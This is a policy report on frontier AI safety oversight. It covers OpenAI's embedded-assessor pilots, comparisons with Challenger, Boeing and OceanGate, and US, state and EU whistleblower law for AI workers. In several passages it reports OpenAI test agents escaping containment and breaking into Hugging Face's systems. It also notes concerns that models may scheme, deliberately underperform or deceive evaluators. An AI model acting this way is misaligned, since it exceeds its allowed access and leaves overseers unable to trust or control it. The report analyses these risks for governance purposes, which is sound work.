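California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are allegations, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce dated emails and meeting records like those investigators used at Texas City and Boeing.

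### The embedded assessors

On September 12, Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, matching a pledge by Anthropic. Such evaluators would work inside the company but not depend on it for promotion, so staff might tell them about concerns they would not take to a manager. Anthropic later agreed to give METR's staff office space and access to internal tools and systems. It told its employees to share information with METR's staff, except in categories such as model designs.

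OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behavior or inner workings of AI models. These organizations have considerably less access than an employee does.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's safety tests. METR will study one large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged was less than METR had proposed. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

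For anyone with a concern, the most restrictive rules are those on talking to staff. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team may interview. If someone else approaches the team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who fears retaliation therefore cannot raise a concern with the team confidentially. By comparison, pilots can report a hazard to NASA without their airline's permission, and NASA removes their names.

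Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the company had too much control over what the assessors could investigate.

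OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. Some restrictions are reasonable, because assessors who could read everything might leak a model's design, but a company can prevent that without requiring them to disclose which employees have approached them.

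Apollo won some protection for its findings. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details, but cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. If Apollo cannot independently confirm what an employee tells it, it may publish the information only if OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

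## Do lessons from engineering accidents apply to frontier AI?

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that tests were rushed and that executives might put profit first, much as engineers did at NASA, Boeing and OceanGate. Similar complaints do not prove that the same remedies will work. Some remedies depend only on how people in a company behave, but others depend on how the machine fails, and an AI model fails very differently from a booster joint.

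### The case for the analogy

In early 2024, a former spacecraft test engineer who had gone on to write AI risk standards drew lessons from the Challenger disaster in *Reflections on safety*, an essay for OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The engineer argued that developers were enlarging their models before assessing the risks, as NASA had bent its safety criteria to keep its launch schedule. The engineer also argued that models often behaved in ways nobody expected, which suggested that their developers understood them no better than NASA had understood its O-rings.

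*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument more fully, comparing AI companies with the organizations involved in the Challenger and 737 MAX accidents and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The paper argues that AI companies face production pressure from rivals and from competition between the United States and China, and that they treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe. It also argues that divisions between teams keep safety findings from the people who decide on releases, and that developers write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

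Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) focus on the last of these problems in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Citing the 737 MAX, they call for independent auditors with access to confidential information. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have already found flaws that developers then fixed before release. But outside assessors like these depend on the companies' goodwill and seldom examine how a company makes safety decisions. Employees are also likely to notice a danger before any outsider does, because people learn to judge frontier models mainly by building them.

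Barkett and colleagues chose their three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can show how these pressures lead to disaster but not how often. They also concede that the evidence from AI companies fits two explanations, a drift toward danger or an honest effort to learn under difficult conditions. To tell these apart, they suggest checking whether companies change their safety policies after learning something new about safety or after a competitor acts. So far there are examples of both. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause looks like a response to competition, while OpenAI's delays after its agents broke into Hugging Face look more like learning.

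### Byrnes's two answers

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that developers could safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, by adopting best practices from other kinds of engineering. He wanted hundreds of pages setting out what a system should do in each application and how much error was acceptable. Many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction reject this approach, and Achiam called their rejection of it "one of the dumbest mistakes" that such a clever group had ever made.

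Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety, replied in February 2026 with *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He had worked at a firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. He explains that such engineers know exactly what a device must do and in what conditions, and understand it well enough to predict its performance from its parts. They then take many measurements in tests, because a reading that differs from the prediction can help them find something they missed.

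His first answer is no, because nobody can write that kind of specification for AGI. He imagines asking an AI to do what Jeff Bezos did and build a hugely valuable company. In 1994, nobody could have told Bezos how to run a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. A list of prohibitions would not solve the problem either, because an AI that followed it literally would find loopholes. If developers knew how to make the AI follow the intent behind the list, a single rule against doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages.

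Byrnes's second answer is yes, because AGI will need the deep understanding that these engineers aim for. The probe's sensor had to work the first time it met the sun's heat, and the first AI systems with a chance to take power irreversibly would likewise have to behave well without a rehearsal. Byrnes admits he doesn't know how to achieve this. He also thinks AI companies lack the ability, culture, time and, mostly, even the desire to try.

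One reader commented that AI companies already write long and growing documents on how their models should behave. Another wanted developers to make models extremely reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. His essay relies on reasoning, without measurements. It is most convincing about an AI that runs a company unsupervised, and less so about a coding assistant whose job people can describe and whose access they can limit.

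### Arnold on stopping, Rao on ordinary risk

Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, argued in 2023 that careful AI development is hard to organize even if the technical plan is sound. The plan he discussed, similar to OpenAI's, was to build more capable systems in steps and use each one to help make the next safe. At every step, somebody has to ask whether the next system is safe to run and be willing to stop indefinitely. Stopping leaves researchers idle or worried about layoffs, and those who disagree with stopping can take their knowledge to a less careful rival. Engineers who have put up with pointless security rules may also work around the useful ones.

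Arnold judged from experience that safety of this kind had to be among a company's top three priorities, because a company neglects anything lower. He also cited a group of five hospitals that reported cutting its rate of serious safety errors over about eight years, though he was not sure he believed its figures. The training pauses of 2026 came only after models had acted without authorization, whereas Arnold's plan requires companies to stop before that happens.

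The writer Venkatesh Rao thinks people should manage AI risk much as they manage the risk of a submersible imploding (*The Titan Affair*, 2023, quoted in Bownds, 2023, *Managing the risks of AI in pragmatic ways*). Days after the Titan imploded, he wrote that Stockton Rush had misread the rules for pressure vessels as a mature field's resistance to innovation. Rao saw the rules as justified caution in a field that engineers had improved by trial and error without fully understanding it. He worried less about AI turning on humanity than about users becoming as overconfident as Rush. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* similarly describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic new policies.

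Rao's advice about rules has held up better than his account of the danger. The user overconfidence he describes does not explain why agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into another company's systems. Still, containment failure is a familiar engineering problem, and ordinary precautions might have helped.

### When there is no rule to break

The first eroded O-ring was a measurable departure from NASA's design, but frontier AI has few requirements specific enough to measure departures from. Barkett and colleagues note that where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. This complicates their argument, because people can't normalize deviations from a rule that doesn't exist. A company's earlier promises are a better baseline, since outsiders can read them and check when they were made.

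A system can also do what its designers specified and still cause harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a US health care model that estimated how ill patients were from the cost of their care. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias.

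Before the Challenger launch, Allan McDonald could object that the temperature was outside the range the motor was qualified for. An AI researcher who thinks a new design hides too much of a model's reasoning has no such range to cite. The researcher has to argue from judgment, and when judgments conflict, whoever has the authority to decide usually prevails. Companies can reduce this problem by deciding, before they train a model, which results would stop its release.

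AI companies can list unacceptable outcomes without specifying everything a model should do. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends a method widely used in aviation, in which analysts look for the events and interactions that could lead to such outcomes. A test agent reaching outside systems is one example. If a company had listed that outcome in advance, staff could report it as a violation without first proving how dangerous it was.

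In other industries, engineers explain why they think a system is safe in a safety case, a structured argument they keep up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, look more broadly at what AI companies could learn from the engineering of systems such as aircraft flight controls. A safety case would give an objector a written claim to challenge, though that claim might not be strong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites Greenblatt's view that AI companies probably won't produce highly convincing safety cases, partly because they would have to rule out scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

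### Evidence from failures and tests

Thiokol could measure how slowly a cold O-ring sprang back. AI developers have one advantage over Thiokol, since they can copy a model, keep its logs and replay an incident, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face break-in. But they usually can't trace a model's behavior to a cause as definite as a cold O-ring. Barkett and colleagues accept that AI failures are more diffuse, and that it is often unclear whether odd behavior is a warning or normal.

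An employee may therefore have a record of what a model did but no explanation for it. A manager who demands an explanation before acting will dismiss many reports that deserve attention. A better response is to preserve the logs and ask someone else to look for the same behavior in other settings. Companies should also treat any change that makes a model harder to observe as a safety decision. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had warned about such a change.

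Tests also have to resemble real use. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing defended the MCAS software partly by pointing to its successful record in a military tanker, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways. Unlike an aircraft, an AI model may also behave differently because someone is testing it. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable models to be more likely to perform badly on purpose or give deceptive answers.

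This makes staged approval riskier for AI than for a submersible. A dive to 1,000 meters gives engineers some evidence of how a submersible will behave at 2,000. Byrnes compares gradual AI testing to setting off larger and larger nuclear bombs to find out whether one will ignite the atmosphere. The small explosions cannot show that the biggest will be safe. His comparison assumes that the danger appears suddenly, but some dangers appear early, as when OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Testing in stages is still useful for finding problems, but a good result at one stage is not enough reason to drop a concern about the next.

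### Who is harmed, and who learns

Rao noted that Rush had ridden in his own vessel and that his passengers had agreed to terms describing the risks. OceanGate had misled its customers about the hull's record, but they knew the craft was experimental. People harmed by an AI system may never have used it. Neither Hugging Face nor Elaine Herzberg had agreed to be part of the tests run by OpenAI and Uber, respectively.

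A company therefore can't answer a safety concern by saying that its customers accepted the risk. Its staff also need a way to reach someone who represents the public. Some developers fear that AI could kill them too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. Rush also had a personal reason, since he piloted his own submersible, but he still died in it.

Many safety rules followed deaths. Brundage and colleagues point out that the United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Rao expected AI to follow the same pattern, with people acting only after a few tragedies. Byrnes fears a failure that leaves nobody able to correct it, and Barkett and colleagues add that investigators might not be able to work out what went wrong.

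These writers have different accidents in mind. Companies can learn a lot from a break-in at a software firm, but those lessons may not apply to a far more capable AI system. If the worst failure must never happen even once, near misses and early warnings from staff become the main evidence. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), written by someone who had worked in oil refining and chemicals, describes near-miss investigation as a standard part of reliability engineering. An industry can also seek regulation early for commercial reasons. US aviation leaders supported a 1926 law requiring some certification because they thought air travel could not reach its full potential without it.

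### When safety experts disagree

Roger Boisjoly said that no engineer at Thiokol argued for launching Challenger. AI safety specialists are much more divided. Achiam and Byrnes both worry about human extinction but disagree on how to prevent it. Kroll and colleagues argue that talk of existential risk distracts from how harm arises in real organizations. They also reject the idea that AI is too new for established safety science to apply.

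When experts disagree about whether a model is safe, a manager who wants to release it doesn't have to bully anyone to find a qualified person who thinks it is. An objector who claims to speak for "safety" may represent only one school of thought. A company can ask each side to write down what it expects to happen and what evidence would change its mind, since counting experts will not settle the dispute.

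### Which lessons carry over

Kroll and colleagues argue that safety depends on organizations and incentives, whatever the technology. Their argument is persuasive for lessons about people, since a researcher who fears for her job may keep quiet whether she works on hardware or software. But lessons about inspecting and testing machines apply to frontier AI only if AI systems are also similar to those machines.

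| Lesson | What has to be alike | Use for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Have someone outside the project's management rule on safety disputes | Organizations | Applies directly |
| Answer objections in writing and protect the objector | Organizations | Applies directly |
| Don't treat a run of successes as proof | Neither, because it is a matter of statistics | Applies strongly, because each new model differs from the last |
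| Check a design against detailed rules | Machines | Works for tasks and limits that people can specify |
| Expand use in stages | Machines, because early stages must predict later ones | Helps to find problems but can't rule them out |
| Improve the rules after accidents | The scale of harm | Works only if people can recover from the failure |

*Reflections on safety* presents the Navy's SUBSAFE program, in which separate offices enforce settled requirements, as a model. An AI company could set up similar offices, but they would have few settled requirements to enforce.

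A commenter on Arnold's *High Reliability Orgs and AI Companies* argued that most lessons from aviation and medicine will not transfer to AI, because people in those fields understand their work well enough to use checklists. The commenter made an exception for just culture and for encouraging people to report problems, but expected that importing expensive procedures that do not fit would lead to normalization of deviance.

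Even the organizational lessons need some adjustment. AI researchers can leave for a rival, which gives them bargaining power when they object but also makes a pause by one company less effective. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies discuss their own dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Staff there may find it easier to talk about danger but still find it just as hard to stop a particular release.

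## What protection does an AI worker who reports a danger have?

A company may be able to lawfully fire an AI researcher for telling the government about a danger her managers won't act on. This depends on where she works, what her job is and whether the danger involves a violation of the law. Most American whistleblower laws protect reports of violations, but few rules limit how companies build or test AI, so a researcher who reports a dangerous but legal practice may not be protected.

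Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They argue that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the break-in coming and warned a government agency.

Lawmakers can close this gap by protecting reports of serious danger even when no one has broken a rule, as New York and Illinois do. They can also make more of the dangerous conduct illegal, so that reporting it counts as reporting a violation, as the European Union does. California has done a little of both.

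### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its whistleblower section protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify. An engineer who discovers such an ability while repairing a server probably does not, and neither does an outside contractor.

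These employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

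Sayidali and colleagues consider this threshold too high, and the Hugging Face case supports their view. An autonomous cyberattack is on the list, but an employee who foresaw the break-in would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that such an attack could do more than $1 billion in damage.

The same employees can also report that the company has violated SB 53 itself, which will often be easier. The law requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. An employee who reports that the company skipped a step in its framework does not have to show that 50 people might die. If the framework is vague, however, employees will have little to report.

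SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or outside safety groups. Companies may not use contracts to block protected reports. In court, the contributing-factor test applies, and the judge can order temporary relief before the case ends.

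Companies above the revenue threshold must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee every month on the investigation and send reports at least once a quarter to officers and directors, except any who are accused. The monthly updates address a common complaint at Boeing that people who filed reports did not always hear the outcome. Anonymity will be harder to provide, because only three or four people may know about a particular test.

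California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected violations of law to the government or to a manager. An engineer who repairs servers is protected if she reports that the company ignored its published framework, but not if she reports a danger that breaks no rule.

### New York, Illinois and federal contractors

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and leaves whistleblowing to the state's general employment law. Since 2022, that law has protected workers who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the activity causing it is legal. It covers former employees and many independent contractors. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger.

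Sayidali and colleagues write that states mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct, and they name New York as the exception. Illinois is also an exception, because since January 2025 its general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who in good faith tell a supervisor or a government agency about a substantial and specific danger. The Act defines "employee" broadly but excludes people who actually run their own business.

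Some AI workers may also have federal protection already. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* describes two statutes that protect employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, including to members of Congress. Several frontier AI companies sell to the US government, so their staff may qualify. The statutes do not expressly require the danger to involve the government contract, but an employer would probably argue that it must.

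An executive order that President Trump signed on November 20, 2026, could discourage AI workers from reporting dangers. It requires federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. The order leaves the whistleblower statutes unchanged and does not mention employees, so a manager who learns that an employee has spoken to a congressional committee may not know how to react.

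### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. A worker in the EU who reports that a company failed to evaluate a dangerous model can therefore be reporting a breach of the law, whereas the same failure might not be illegal in the United States.

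The directive covers employees, freelancers, trainees, job applicants, former staff and people working for contractors and suppliers. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. If a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons. This rule is more generous to workers than the American contributing-factor test.

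Workers can report directly to the authorities. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them further questions through an encrypted channel. For the tool's first eight months, the EU's Whistleblower Directive did not yet protect people for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

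Member states apply the directive through their own laws. A researcher in San Francisco can report a danger through the AI Office's tool, and staying anonymous may protect her. But if her American employer identifies her, European employment law probably won't stop the company from firing her.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect workers who report an "AI security vulnerability," meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo at OpenAI, as he describes it, would probably have qualified.

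Workers could also report an "AI violation," which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that a violation had occurred.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It would apply beyond frontier companies, for example to a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients need care. Workers could report to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague they reasonably believe has authority to deal with the problem.

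The bill takes its procedures and burdens of proof from AIR21, the aviation whistleblower law. Unlike AIR21, it would let a worker take the case to a jury in federal trial court if the Labor Department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

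Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill would give whistleblowers six years to file a claim, but the effective deadline may be shorter. The six years apply to lawsuits, and a worker has to complain to the Labor Department before suing, for which AIR21 allows only 90 days. Unless Congress clarifies the wording, a worker who relies on the six-year figure could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the right to sue.

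The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could also exclude the first person to notice a danger. If she tells her manager right away, the company has not yet failed to respond, because it has had no chance to. Her warning might not qualify for protection unless the danger also breaks a federal law or involves a security lapse. An employer that wants to hear about problems early should want this fixed too.

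### Where the proposals stand

In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill itself by unanimous consent, which skips most of the usual steps. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains that a single objection can block a bill under this procedure. The bill was still pending on November 5.

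The House version, H.R. 3460, has been with the Education and Workforce Committee since May 2025. By late November 2026, the committee had not held a markup, where members amend and vote on a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). H.R. 8516, a broader bill that includes support for AI whistleblowers, had not had a markup either.

Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. The whistleblower bill has Democratic co-sponsors and could return, but it has not yet had a vote despite support from both parties.

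Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the House version. In June 2026, he and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, with its own whistleblower section. Sayidali and colleagues say that section has some of the same strengths, but they call Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. They see the bill's defining feature as its protection for workers who report dangers even when no law has been broken.

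### Would Congress override state protections?

The draft would also have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the draft would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. The one on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

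Whistleblowing is not one of those areas. The bill also leaves generally applicable state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). New York's and Illinois's general whistleblower laws would therefore probably still apply.

SB 53's protections are more exposed to a change in federal law. Even if they stayed in force, they partly depend on the company's duties under SB 53. If Congress replaced the rule that a company must publish and follow a safety framework, an employee could no longer report a breach of that rule under SB 53 and would instead have to show a danger from a catastrophic risk.

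Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On November 19, she proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. So far, the federal government has tried to override state AI laws mainly through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

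The White House can also discourage states from acting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill that would have let whistleblowers sue. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a February 2026 letter, and it did not pass (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in the coming session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

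### Proposed amendments

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees of frontier AI companies, wants Congress to pass Grassley's bill with changes. It set these out with another research group in July 2026 in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, where Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend deleting the phrase about failing to respond. They argue that the phrase would make whistleblowers prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that an employer could point to any token gesture as a response. The first argument is somewhat overstated, since a worker would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The second argument and the problem of the first warning are stronger objections to the phrase.

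AIWI also wants to protect anyone who has access to an unreleased AI system under a written agreement. Many outside evaluators work for nonprofits, not for the AI company they are examining. The bill would stop a nonprofit from firing an evaluator who went to a regulator, but it would not stop the AI company from ending her access. Congress closed a similar gap in 2010, when it extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections to employees of subsidiaries. The Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the worker was employed by a subsidiary.

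A third proposal is for the federal bill to cover violations of state AI laws. Otherwise, it might not protect someone who reports that a company has broken SB 53.

Several of the amendments concern what AI workers stand to lose. Self-reported figures suggest that Anthropic engineers earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half of an engineer's pay is equity and a court counts only the cash when it awards double back pay, she gets back only what she lost. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI. AIWI wants the bill to count equity explicitly, protect foreign workers whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer, and let whistleblowers keep their jobs while a case continues if there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation.

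AIWI proposes that the law presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, though the employer could rebut this. California's general employment law already includes such a presumption. AIWI also proposes banning contracts that discourage reports, even if the company never enforces them. This ban would cover the kind of non-disparagement agreement OpenAI used until 2024.

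The bill's proposed penalties are harder to judge. A company could be fined up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or $200 million on revenue of $20 billion. A fine that large would get directors' attention, but it would also give the company more reason to fight every case. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. Since the bill exists largely to protect such reports, the five-year maximum would apply to many ordinary cases.

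AIWI's boldest proposal would protect some disclosures to the public. The worker would have to show that earlier reports had failed, that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation, or that she reasonably believed the danger was serious and imminent. Federal employees already have some protection for disclosing directly to the public, although AIWI describes this as unprecedented in the United States. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights.

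### Objections to broader protection

AI companies could reasonably worry about their trade secrets, because a report on how a model hides its reasoning might have to describe the model's design. But the AI bill protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company, so it would not protect a worker who gave that design to a competitor. The worker faces a greater risk than the company. The federal protection for confidential disclosures of trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law, so a worker who reports a danger that breaks no law may fall outside it, and the company could sue her. Congress could fix this by extending the trade-secrets protection to every report that the AI bill protects.

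A detailed warning about a model's ability to design weapons could help someone build one, even if the warning is unclassified. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, so it would not excuse an illegal leak of classified information, and AIWI would exclude such information from its protection for public disclosures. The bill would let a worker send an unclassified warning to any member of Congress, but it does not set up a secure way to do so. An encrypted federal channel like the AI Office's would reduce the risk without narrowing anyone's rights.

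Courts have applied the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades in cases about federal employees, although another objection is that it is too vague for a field whose experts disagree about what is dangerous. Courts have looked at how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A warning that a test environment has an open connection to the internet should do well on all three. A warning that a future model might seize power would do well on seriousness but could fall short on likelihood and timing. The standard may therefore be too strict for warnings about the most extreme dangers, whereas companies are likely to fear that it is too loose.

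Some workers who expect to lose their jobs might also report a danger in bad faith, and the 90-day presumption would make this more tempting. An employer could rebut the presumption with records of poor performance from before the report, and a worker who knew her claim was false would not meet the reasonable-belief requirement. But the penalty for a frivolous complaint under AIR21's procedures is small. The EU directive goes further by requiring member states to penalize people who knowingly make false reports.

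### One evaluator, three conversations

Suppose a large frontier AI company hires a freelance evaluator to examine a new model. The company promised in its published safety framework to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluator learns that the company skipped the test to meet a release date. She tells the manager of her contract, then a regulator, and finally an outside safety group. For each of these three reports, the table shows whether each law or proposal would protect her if the company ended her contract because of it.

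| Law or proposal | Telling the manager | Telling a regulator | Telling the safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, because she is not an employee | No, for the same reason | No |
| New York's general law | Yes, if she reasonably believes there is a specific danger or a violation of law | Yes, on the same grounds | No |
| Illinois's general law | Probably not, if she really runs her own business | Probably not, for the same reason | No |
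| EU directive, if a member state's law governs her work | Yes, if she has reasonable grounds to think the company breached the AI Act | Yes, on the same grounds | Only in limited circumstances |
| Federal bill as introduced | Uncertain, because the company may not yet have failed to respond | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company has ignored a specific danger | No |
| Federal bill with AIWI's amendments | Yes, if there is a specific danger or a violation of law | Yes, on the same grounds | Possibly, if public disclosure is justified |

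If the evaluator were an employee on the company's safety team, SB 53 would protect her first two conversations, because skipping a test promised in the framework violates the law. So a freelancer in California could lose her contract for a report that an employee on the safety team could safely make.

A broken promise may not be enough under the other laws. In New York, the evaluator would have to explain why skipping this test creates a specific danger or breaks a law. Under the federal bill, she might also argue that the company broke federal consumer law by deceiving its customers, but that would be harder if few customers had relied on the promise.

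The third conversation is the riskiest. Under the EU directive, the evaluator could go public if the regulator did not take appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She could go public sooner if the danger to the public was imminent, or if reporting to the regulator was likely to be useless or to expose her to retaliation. The directive's preamble mentions civil society organizations as possible recipients of public disclosures, though a private conversation with one might not count as a public disclosure.

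None of the American laws in the table protects the third conversation, nor does the federal bill as introduced. An evaluator who needs technical advice before approaching a regulator would be safer asking a lawyer how to get it without revealing confidential information. Mikita Balesni says OpenAI fired him for speaking too much to outside safety organizations, whose staff are often best able to tell a worker whether her concern is justified.
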